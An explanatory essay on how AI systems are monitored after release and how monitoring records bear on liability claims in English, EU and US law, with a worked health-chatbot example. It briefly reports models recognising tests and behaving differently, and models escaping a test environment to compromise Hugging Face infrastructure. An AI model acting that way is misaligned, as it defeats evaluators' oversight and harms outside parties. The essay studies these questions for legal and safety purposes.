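# Testing and monitoring AI systems after release, and its use in deciding liability

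## What is tested after release, and what an injured person has to prove

Post-market monitoring of artificial intelligence is the planned collection and analysis of data on how an AI system performs once people are using it. Drug regulators and transport safety boards have long done similar work on medicines and accidents. An AI system usually has a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses the system in its own work. Both may monitor the system after release, mainly to find and repair faults. If someone is harmed, the records they keep can also help to show in court whether the system was unsafe, what the company knew at the time, and whether the system caused the injury.

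### Why tests before release miss harms

Before release, providers test a system on prompts that their staff have written or collected, many of them chosen to provoke failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes three weaknesses in this practice. The prompts cover too few of the ways people will use the system, they are skewed towards hostile and unusual requests, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

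Real users also write things that no tester would think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who had devised a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When later messages contained only the code, the software that scans for danger did not react. The researchers also ran four published safety tests, and on two of them Ash and six general-purpose models all scored close to 100%.

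The safety of an answer also depends on who is asking. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model grade health and financial advice twice, once blind and once with a profile of an invented person receiving it. For highly vulnerable people, the profile lowered the average grade for the same advice from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same grading scheme to 15,555 real health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in five contained a high-risk answer. For 5,657 of the conversations, the user's earlier chats included something relevant, such as an ulcer or a past operation. When the grader was given this information, about a quarter of the conversations it had rated low-risk became high-risk, and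 ratings of fitness advice worsened most. The grader was again a language model, the volunteers were paid crowdworkers, and nobody checked whether anyone fell ill, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the change is easier to believe, since advice to fast or lift weights suits some people and not others.

AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. One fault-free answer is therefore weak evidence about later answers, even if the prompt was well chosen. Rare faults are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues forecast that one kind of misbehaviour in the model GPT-5.4 would appear 1.7 times in 100,000, but in live traffic it appeared 35 times in 100,000. Even at that higher rate, a test of 1,000 representative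 prompts would miss the fault about seven times in ten.

Test results also become outdated. Drift, meaning a change over time in a system's inputs or surroundings, can make it work less well even if the software stays the same, and providers also update the software constantly. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, the share of high-risk answers rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in two of them with GPT-5.2. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it, so the rise does not prove that the updates caused harm, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer version is safer. A model's name is also not enough to identify which system a person used. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during the life of one release than between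 releases. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, may partly explain this.

Other firms build models into their own products. A clinic may add its own instructions, connect the model to patient records and put the clinic's logo on the screen. The company that trained the model has then tested something rather different from what the patient uses.

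### Who holds which information

The provider of a chatbot usually has the logs, which record the system's inputs and outputs, when they occurred, and which version was running. It also has the test results, internal alarms and user complaints, and it alone can compare one user's experience with everybody else's. A company further up the supply chain may know much less. The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot tell how people use it unless the firms that built on it monitor its use and report back, a gap that Rao and colleagues found described repeatedly in the literature. Logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and business customers' contracts often include privacy promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that because these companies share so little information, it is hard to work out which risks are likely or serious.

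Deployers know things that the provider's logs don't contain, such as what staff told patients about the tool and whether a nurse read its answers first. The user knows what he did after reading the advice, and his doctors know what happened to his body. Users may have more evidence than they realise. The volunteers who donated their ChatGPT histories got them through an ordinary export function, and the files recorded which model had answered. But a user cannot tell from an export whether the company had already seen the same fault in other people's conversations.

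Some people at risk have no record because they never used the system. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention a case in which ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. An injured person's lawyer therefore depends heavily on disclosure (called discovery in the United States), in which a court orders the other side to hand over documents and data.

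### Monitoring, testing, audit and investigation

People in the field use these words loosely, and the NIST report counts any measurement after release as monitoring. Narrower definitions are more useful in a legal dispute because the activities produce different kinds of evidence.

Continuous monitoring tracks real use as it happens and produces rates, trends and dated alarms. It cannot by itself show what would have happened under a different version of the system, because nobody controls what users type.

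In repeated testing, the tester runs the same chosen inputs on a schedule or after every update, so any change in the results comes from the system or from chance. A replay test does this for a single event by running a recorded input, such as the conversation that preceded an injury, many times to measure how often the harmful output recurs.

In an outside audit, people who do not work for the provider examine the system or the provider's practices. Their access ranges from full to almost none. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that outside researchers can usually only type in questions and read the answers, while trusted third parties may also see internal documents.

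Investigation after an incident, by contrast, starts with a known harm and works back to its causes. Transport is the usual model. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) credits accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards with a sharp fall in deaths, though only in high-income countries.

In the study of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues ran the published tests and also sampled 20,000 real conversations. A language model flagged possible mentions of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the safety software had missed. They found three in which a user who spoke of self-harm received no crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues call this review an "ecological audit", but four of the six authors work for Ash's provider, so it is monitoring, and an opponent in court would treat it as the company's account of itself. The review also establishes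 a date by which the company knew about those three conversations.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claim for compensation requires a wrong, some damage, and a causal link between the two. The wrong depends on the kind of liability. In negligence, it is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), an instruction that California judges can give to juries, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. English judges also ask separately whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and whether the loss was foreseeable.

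Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it was careful. The claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage.

In England, an injured person faces a real obstacle in showing that a chatbot is a "product" for this purpose. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, though they have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the English statute on strict liability will generally apply only where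 the AI is part of a physical object, such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is to review how the law treats pure software. For now, an English patient misled by a chatbot will probably have to prove negligence, unless they can rely on a contract with the company.

That makes notice important, meaning what a company knew or should have known about a danger at a given date. In the taskforce's view, the developer of a specialised medical tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely to occur and to cause harm, and that the professionals using the tool would find them hard to spot. Because the test includes what the company should have known, it cannot escape liability simply by leaving complaints unread. Notice matters less in strict liability, but related questions can arise under the development-risk defence, which is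 available in some legal systems. Under this defence, the company argues that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the claimant in a civil case has to show that each of these facts is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2025) contrasts this with criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and tells jurors to treat a fact as unproved if they cannot decide. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof, usually the injured person, loses on that fact.

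Causation looks like the weakest point in AI claims. English judges normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach, which may be hard to answer when a system is opaque and seldom behaves the same way twice. The Law Gazette reported the taskforce's own warning that "liability gaps" may open here. Experts can help by running simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. Courts have also relaxed the test before. In *Fairchild*, a 2002 asbestos case, the judges accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk of the disease, because medical science could not establish more. English courts have not extended that exception beyond personal injury, and nobody yet knows whether they would apply it to software.

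### A health chatbot and its six dates

Suppose a provider builds and runs a health advice chatbot based on another company's language model, and a chain of clinics, the deployer, offers it to patients. On day 100, an update makes the chatbot more likely to recommend medicines. On day 120, a patient who takes a blood thinner complains that the chatbot suggested ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. On day 130, an automated check at the provider raises an alarm because the chatbot is increasingly recommending drugs without asking what else the patient takes. On day 150, a second patient takes ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. He had mentioned his blood thinner in a chat weeks earlier. The provider releases a fix on day 170, and the patient who was hospitalized files a claim on day 400.

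| Day | Event | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Update ships | Was the new version defective, or careless to release, given what anyone could then know? |
| 120 | First complaint | Did the provider now have notice of the danger? |
| 130 | Internal alarm | What did it know by now, and how fast should it have acted? |
| 150 | Injury | Did the chatbot's answer cause the bleeding? |
| 170 | Fix ships | Could the provider have made the chatbot safer sooner? |
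| 400 | Claim filed | Is the claim in time, and do the records survive? |

If the patient blames the update of day 100, the old version matters as much as the new one, because the update would be hard to blame if the old version had given the same dangerous answer nearly as often. The update may also help his case, since the taskforce suggests that a developer who has released updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman see that this gives developers a perverse incentive not to release such updates, but expect the fear of liability for failing to repair a known fault to outweigh it.

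A single complaint on day 120 may be one of thousands, and it may have gone to the clinic rather than the provider. The provider will then deny that it had notice. The patient will answer that a company that gives health advice should have had a way to learn of such complaints. The alarm on day 130 is harder to explain away, and the provider then had twenty days to warn users or go back to the old version. The provider's best reply is that alarms are often false. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the automated judge flagged eleven, and clinicians confirmed six of those.

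To prove what happened on day 150, the patient needs the log of his conversation, the exact version of the system that answered him, and his medical records. He also has to persuade the court that he would not have taken ibuprofen without that answer. The fix on day 170 shows that a safer version was possible, though courts differ on how far a later repair counts as proof of earlier fault. The fix does not show whether forty days from alarm to repair was slow or quick for a change that itself needed testing.

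By day 400 the claim is 250 days old. In California that is usually soon enough, since the law firm Shouse Law Group gives the ordinary limit as two years from the injury. A claim against a government agency must be made within six months, so if the clinics were public, his claim against them would probably be too late. Some of the evidence may already be gone. A provider that deletes its logs after 180 days would have erased his conversation on day 330, and the version that answered him has been out of service since day 170. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. An English court could draw inferences against a company whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty, or judge the patient's own evidence more generously.

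## European law on monitoring and proof

A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot will often have an easier case in Germany than in England, because EU law now treats software as a product. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product, even if it was careful, has to pay for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. An AI provider will normally count as the manufacturer.

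The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Most chatbots in use today were released earlier, so the 1985 rules still govern them, though lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software at all. These chatbots may not stay under the 1985 rules for long, because one of the Directive's recitals (the explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide courts without binding them) treats software as newly released on the day an update substantially modifies it.

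### Control through updates

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That rule suited products that stay the same after release, such as kettles, but a provider can change a chatbot every week. The Directive therefore ties liability to the manufacturer's control over the product instead. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies or approves updates, or if it is able to supply them, itself or through another firm. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore keeps control until it shuts the service down, even if it never changes the code.

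The Directive's text leaves it unclear whether the developer of a model that anyone can download counts as able to supply updates, since the developer can publish a better version but cannot make people install it. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, Article 7(2)(e) directs the court to consider the date that control ended instead of the release date when judging the product. For example, if a health chatbot was released in 2027 and its provider still controls it in 2029, patients may by then be entitled to expect it to ask which medicines they take. In that case, the provider cannot defend itself by saying that nobody expected this in 2027. However, under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

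Article 11 still contains the defence that the defect arose after the product was placed on the market, but a manufacturer cannot use it when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A provider is liable if its update introduces a fault or if it leaves a dangerous fault unrepaired. Drift is harder because nobody has changed the software. The injured person would have to argue that an update had become necessary to keep the system safe, and monitoring data would usually be the best evidence of when it became necessary.

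### Faults that nobody could have discovered

Monitoring matters even more for the development-risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), this defence depends on the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", which the manufacturer has to prove. The relevant period used to end on the day of release, but now includes the whole time the manufacturer controls the product.

The article is poorly drafted. It refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, so a provider might argue that it need only show that the fault was undiscoverable at release. That reading would make the added reference to the period of control pointless, and the recital on this defence mentions only that period.

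The longer period weakens the defence considerably. Williams and colleagues found a fault in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, which a test of 1,000 prompts would probably miss. A reviewer who reads 10,000 real conversations has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one example, though he still has to recognise it. A provider could plausibly call the fault undiscoverable on the day of release, but not a month later. Leaving the conversations unread doesn't help the provider, as with notice in negligence. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had already held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did.

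A provider can argue that its private logs are not "scientific and technical knowledge". This argument seems weak where the methods for finding the fault are public and the provider already has the data on its servers. It is stronger where privacy law or a contract with a hospital prevents the provider from reading the conversations. Courts will have to decide whether such data count as accessible.

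Courts may also ask how specific the unknown danger has to be. In 1995 the German Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a mineral-water company after a bottle exploded, because the industry knew that reused bottles could burst, even though no inspection could find every cracked one. It is now well known that language models sometimes give wrong medical advice. By analogy, a provider could not use the defence just because a particular wrong answer was hard to predict.

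### Disclosure and presumptions

The burden of proof stays with the injured person, but the Directive eases it by giving access to evidence and allowing the court to presume some facts.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence that the defendant has. This is a large change for German courts, which have traditionally ordered far less disclosure than English or American ones. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if it consists of millions of log entries. A provider can also request evidence from the claimant's side, such as the patient's medical records and his own copy of the chat, if it shows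 why it needs them.

Article 9 covers only existing evidence. It does not require a provider to run a replay test, and a provider that never measured how often its chatbot recommends dangerous drug combinations has no measurements to disclose. Studies of incentives could examine whether the duty to disclose discourages companies from keeping records.

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court must also presume that it caused the damage in this case.

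Article 10(4) is the rule most obviously suited to AI. It applies if the claimant, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, in particular because of technical complexity, and can show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume whichever the claimant could not fully prove. According to a recital, a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that the difficulties are excessive. The meaning of "likely" is uncertain. It must require less than full proof, or the rule would be useless, but national courts differ on what full proof is.

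All these presumptions are rebuttable, and good monitoring records help the provider rebut them, for instance by allowing it to show that an update did not make a dangerous answer more common. A company that collected no data may lack this evidence.

### National differences

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026. In Germany, a new product liability law applies from that day, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026). The law expressly covers software and AI for the first time, and manufacturers can be liable for missing security updates. Austria is late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

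The delay matters to claimants because, under settled EU law, nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian would have to rely on the existing statute, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. The claimant could instead sue the Austrian state for the loss caused by the delay.

The Directive generally forbids states to set stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but it makes an exception for the development-risk defence. A state whose existing law excludes the defence may keep that exclusion if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 rules. A state may also introduce a new exclusion for particular kinds of product if it can justify this in the public interest, so a government could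 in principle deny the defence to makers of medical chatbots. Compensation for pain and suffering and any rules on disclosure before a lawsuit also depend on national law.

### Monitoring, logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The Directive gives claimants access to evidence but does not require anyone to create it. The EU AI Act does require this for "high-risk" systems. Authorities enforce the Act, which does not itself give injured people a right to compensation. Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or grading exams (Annex III), and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I).

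The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the full text. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the provider must write a plan for it as part of the system's technical documentation.

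The Commission was originally supposed to set out the contents of that plan in a binding template by February 2026. The amended article requires only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the template as voluntary. For some time, courts will therefore have little official material for judging whether a plan is adequate.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system, pass relevant data to the provider, and stop using the system if they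 have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 12 specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. A provider of another kind of system might record the time and type of each event but not the user's words, which would make the log of little use for a replay test.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has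 died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. In a later lawsuit, the report would help show when the provider knew of the problem, although a cautious company may report an incident long before it believes its system caused it.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. After that, the article allows the change and does not require the provider to keep a copy of the old version. A provider might also argue that an urgent repair is corrective action and not an investigation, so the ban does not apply. Losing the old version is equally damaging in both cases for an expert who needs to replay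 the patient's conversation.

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order a company to retain data and documents, but only for the systems it supervises. These are chiefly systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms. Under Article 75a(8), information collected through these powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an injured person who brings a claim cannot count on seeing the AI Office's file and will usually have to obtain the same documents from the provider.

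Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A civil court can still treat the facts in the report as evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

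### When Articles 72 and 73 take effect

The amended Act's dates of application are puzzling. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date, with exceptions. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the definition of high-risk systems and most of the duties for them, including the logging rules, apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Articles 72 and 73, in Chapter IX, are not among the exceptions, so on the text they have applied since August 2026, before the definition of high-risk systems applies.

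Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both duties as applying from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reports. A paper on the Omnibus proposal in the document register of the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, argues, however, that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. On this reading, duties outside the postponed sections may formally apply, but nobody is yet subject to them. The paper's example is Article 86, on the right to an explanation, but the argument applies equally to Articles 72 and 73.

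The Council paper's reading is probably right, and other parts of the Act support it. Monitoring under Article 72 has to check compliance with Section 2 of Chapter III, and until Section 2 applies there is nothing to check against. The new date for the guidance, September 2027, is three months before the first high-risk rules begin. Article 111(2) also supports this reading. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III's date of application, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Article 111(2) would therefore exempt a hiring system sold today from Articles 72 and 73, whatever Article 113 means.

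Article 111(2) also has a gap, because Chapter III has no single date of application. Sections 1 to 3 have two different dates, and Section 4, on the bodies that certify systems, has applied since August 2025. A lawyer arguing that the duties already apply could also point out that the legislators rewrote part of Article 72 in the Omnibus and could easily have postponed the rest.

The Commission has not clearly settled the matter. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as the areas where enforcement began in August 2026. The list omits monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems, which is consistent with the Council paper but does not explain the omission. The Omnibus's recitals cite late technical standards as a reason for delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act*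 (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Guidance on what to report, which the Act required by August 2025, is also late. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice of 26 September 2025, presented a draft and a reporting template. The notice still gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft explains what makes an incident serious and how the duty fits with reporting rules in other EU laws. The firm expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared.

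### Whether poor monitoring makes a product defective

If Article 72 applies and a provider ignores it, an injured person might try to rely on Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive, under which a court presumes a defect when mandatory safety requirements are breached. The wording is an obstacle, because the presumption arises if "the product" does not comply, whereas Article 72 is addressed to providers. How well a provider monitors a system does not establish whether the system is safe.

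Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems themselves to have a logging function. The recital on the presumption of defectiveness gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law, so a high-risk system without one should trigger the presumption once Article 12 applies. Deleting the logs too early breaches Article 19, which is a duty on the provider rather than a requirement for the system.

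A missing monitoring plan is a less clear case. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which Article 11 of the AI Act makes a requirement for high-risk systems. A claimant could therefore argue that a system with incomplete documentation is itself non-compliant. The provider would answer that the documents are meant to inform regulators and were not "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered", as Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive requires. The claimant could reply that regulators use the plan to prevent injuries.

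A breach of Article 72 alone probably does not trigger the presumption, though a missing plan might. No court can have decided the point, since the Directive covers only products released after 8 December 2026. Poor monitoring still makes the development-risk defence hard to prove, and if some other presumption applies, the provider may lack the data to rebut it.

### The health chatbot under the Directive

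Suppose the health chatbot with the faulty update of day 100 was first released in Germany in 2027. The patient who bled after taking ibuprofen on day 150 can sue the provider without proving carelessness. The developer of the underlying language model is also liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective, unless it shows that the fault lay in the chatbot's design. The Directive treats the clinic chain as a manufacturer too if it presented itself as one by putting its own name on the chatbot. When several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the provider cannot reduce its liability to him by blaming the clinic.

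To show a defect, the claimant would argue that a clinic's chatbot should ask about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller. Article 7 requires the court to consider the specific needs of the intended users, and many clinic patients take blood thinners. This makes test results from anonymous, healthy users less persuasive, as Kempermann and colleagues' experiment suggests.

The provider cannot argue that the fault arose only with the update, because the update was within its control. The patient also does not need the day 120 complaint to prove that the provider had notice of the fault, although they would in a negligence claim. The complaint and the day 130 alarm still help the patient, because they make it almost impossible for the provider to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault before day 150.

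Once the patient has established the defect, the court should presume causation if internal bleeding typically follows from this kind of defect. The provider can try to rebut this by showing that the patient had already decided to take ibuprofen, or that he would have bled anyway, since blood thinners can cause bleeding on their own. It can also seek a reduction in liability if the patient was at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning on the packet. Under Article 7(3), the repair on day 170 does not prove a defect on its own.

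He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A claim on day 400 is well within that limit, but the provider's logs may be gone by then, since a provider that deletes them after 180 days has kept them for roughly the AI Act's minimum. He would then have to rely on his own copy of the chat, together with Article 10(4) or national rules on lost evidence.

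The AI Act may not cover this chatbot. General health advice is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, so the chatbot would normally be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. Even then, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Medical-device law, which has its own reporting system, would cover the bleeding.

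### The German duty to observe products after sale

Negligence law still applies alongside the Directive, and in Germany it has long required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The leading judgment is the Federal Court of Justice's *Honda* decision of 9 December 1986. A motorcyclist had died after his motorcycle, fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, became unstable at high speed. The court held that a manufacturer's monitoring duty can extend to dangers that arise when owners combine its product with other firms' accessories, and that the German distributor had such a duty too.

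German lawyers distinguish two parts of the duty. In passive observation, a company collects and evaluates the complaints it receives. In active observation, it searches for problems itself, for example in technical journals, accident reports and news of similar products. If it finds a danger, it has to respond, at least with a warning. A chatbot provider could meet the passive part by reading its complaints. The active part would presumably include sampling conversations, where privacy law permits it, and checking what happens when customers connect the chatbot to other software.

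*Honda* matters for AI because few AI products work alone. A clinic may connect the chatbot to its patient records, or a provider may replace the underlying model with a newer one. Under the court's reasoning, a provider that had reason to suspect such a combination was dangerous could not defend itself merely by arguing that its own part worked as designed.

The Directive leaves national claims of this kind intact. They can help people it does not cover, such as someone injured by a chatbot released in 2025, or a business whose equipment is damaged. The claimant has to show that the company failed in its duty and that better monitoring would have prevented the harm. In the chatbot example, the dispute would again centre on the thirty days between the first complaint and the injury.

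### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission once planned to make fault-based claims easier as well. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault had caused the AI system's output. A person unlawfully rejected by a hiring system could have used these rules, whereas the product liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

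The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The question returned after several incidents with AI agents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) introduces an interview with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

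In a plenary debate on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed over whether to revive such rules. As Stanciuc reports, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared a harmful AI model to an exploding phone charger, saying everyone expects the manufacturer to pay for the harm. Van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

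Kokalari is right that the EU has not yet tried out its existing rules, and it would be easier to judge what is missing after a few years of cases under the new Directive. But the AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules, since it provides no compensation, and the Omnibus has just delayed its main duties for high-risk systems. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gap better than Van Sparrentak's charger, because a consumer injured by defective software can already claim under the new Directive. In the break-in, the models escaped during an internal test, before any sale, and the victim was a company, while the Directive compensates only natural persons. Hugging Face would have to rely on a contract or on national negligence law.

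## United States law on monitoring and proof

In the United States, judges in each state have developed their own law on defective products, which differs from state to state, and there is no counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Many judges start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is binding in a state only once that state's courts adopt it, and they may adopt some sections and reject others.

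American courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The Restatement counts tangible goods as products, and other things only if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Some judges have let product liability claims against chatbot companies proceed. A claimant who loses on this point can still sue for negligence, so it makes sense to plead both product liability and negligence.

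### Warning users after release

Under section 10 of the Restatement, a company that sells or distributes a product can be liable for failing to warn about it afterwards, whether or not the product was defective on the day of sale. The claimant has to show that a reasonable seller would have given a warning, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property;
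- the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- a warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal court in New Hampshire applied these conditions to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of one at a racetrack. The only notice about riding there was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. Lawyers for his wife and for the racetrack offered national accident data that the manufacturer, Textron, knew about, and a 2003 letter in which the family of someone killed in a similar fall asked Textron to put a warning on the back. A Textron lawyer had asked the family for details but apparently told nobody else in the company.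 Textron also knew which dealer owned the car. The judge allowed the parties to present the claim at trial.

The judge cited 16 decisions that accept a duty of this kind, but some states, including Illinois, reject it, and Minnesota limits it to "special cases". In *Great Northern v. Honeywell* (2018), Justice Chutich of the Minnesota Supreme Court found that the maker of a motor inside a home ventilator that caught fire after 16 years had no duty to warn the ventilator's users. The developer of a language model inside a clinic's chatbot is in a similar position, because its model reaches patients as part of someone else's product.

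A provider that runs its own chatbot can meet the four conditions more easily than most manufacturers could in 1998. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*, an insurer's guide, notes that the common law does not require manufacturers to monitor their products constantly, but they cannot ignore problems. This standard is less demanding than the German duty of active observation. But what a company should know depends partly on what it can easily find out, and a chatbot's conversations arrive on the provider's own servers. A company that already searches those conversations to learn which features people like would have trouble explaining why it never searched them for dangerous drug combinations.

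The provider can easily identify the people at risk if they have accounts. It may even be able to find those who have mentioned a blood thinner, if privacy law allows the search. The provider might argue that users already know the risk because it displays a disclaimer under every chat that the AI can make mistakes. In *Jenks*, however, the judge asked what a reasonable seller would assume about users, not what the victim actually knew, and treated the dashboard notice as a sign that Textron itself expected people to be unaware of the risk. Users also can't learn from a general disclaimer that ibuprofen is dangerous with a blood thinner. If clinics run the chatbot under their own names, the provider may know only the clinics, but it can still warn them.

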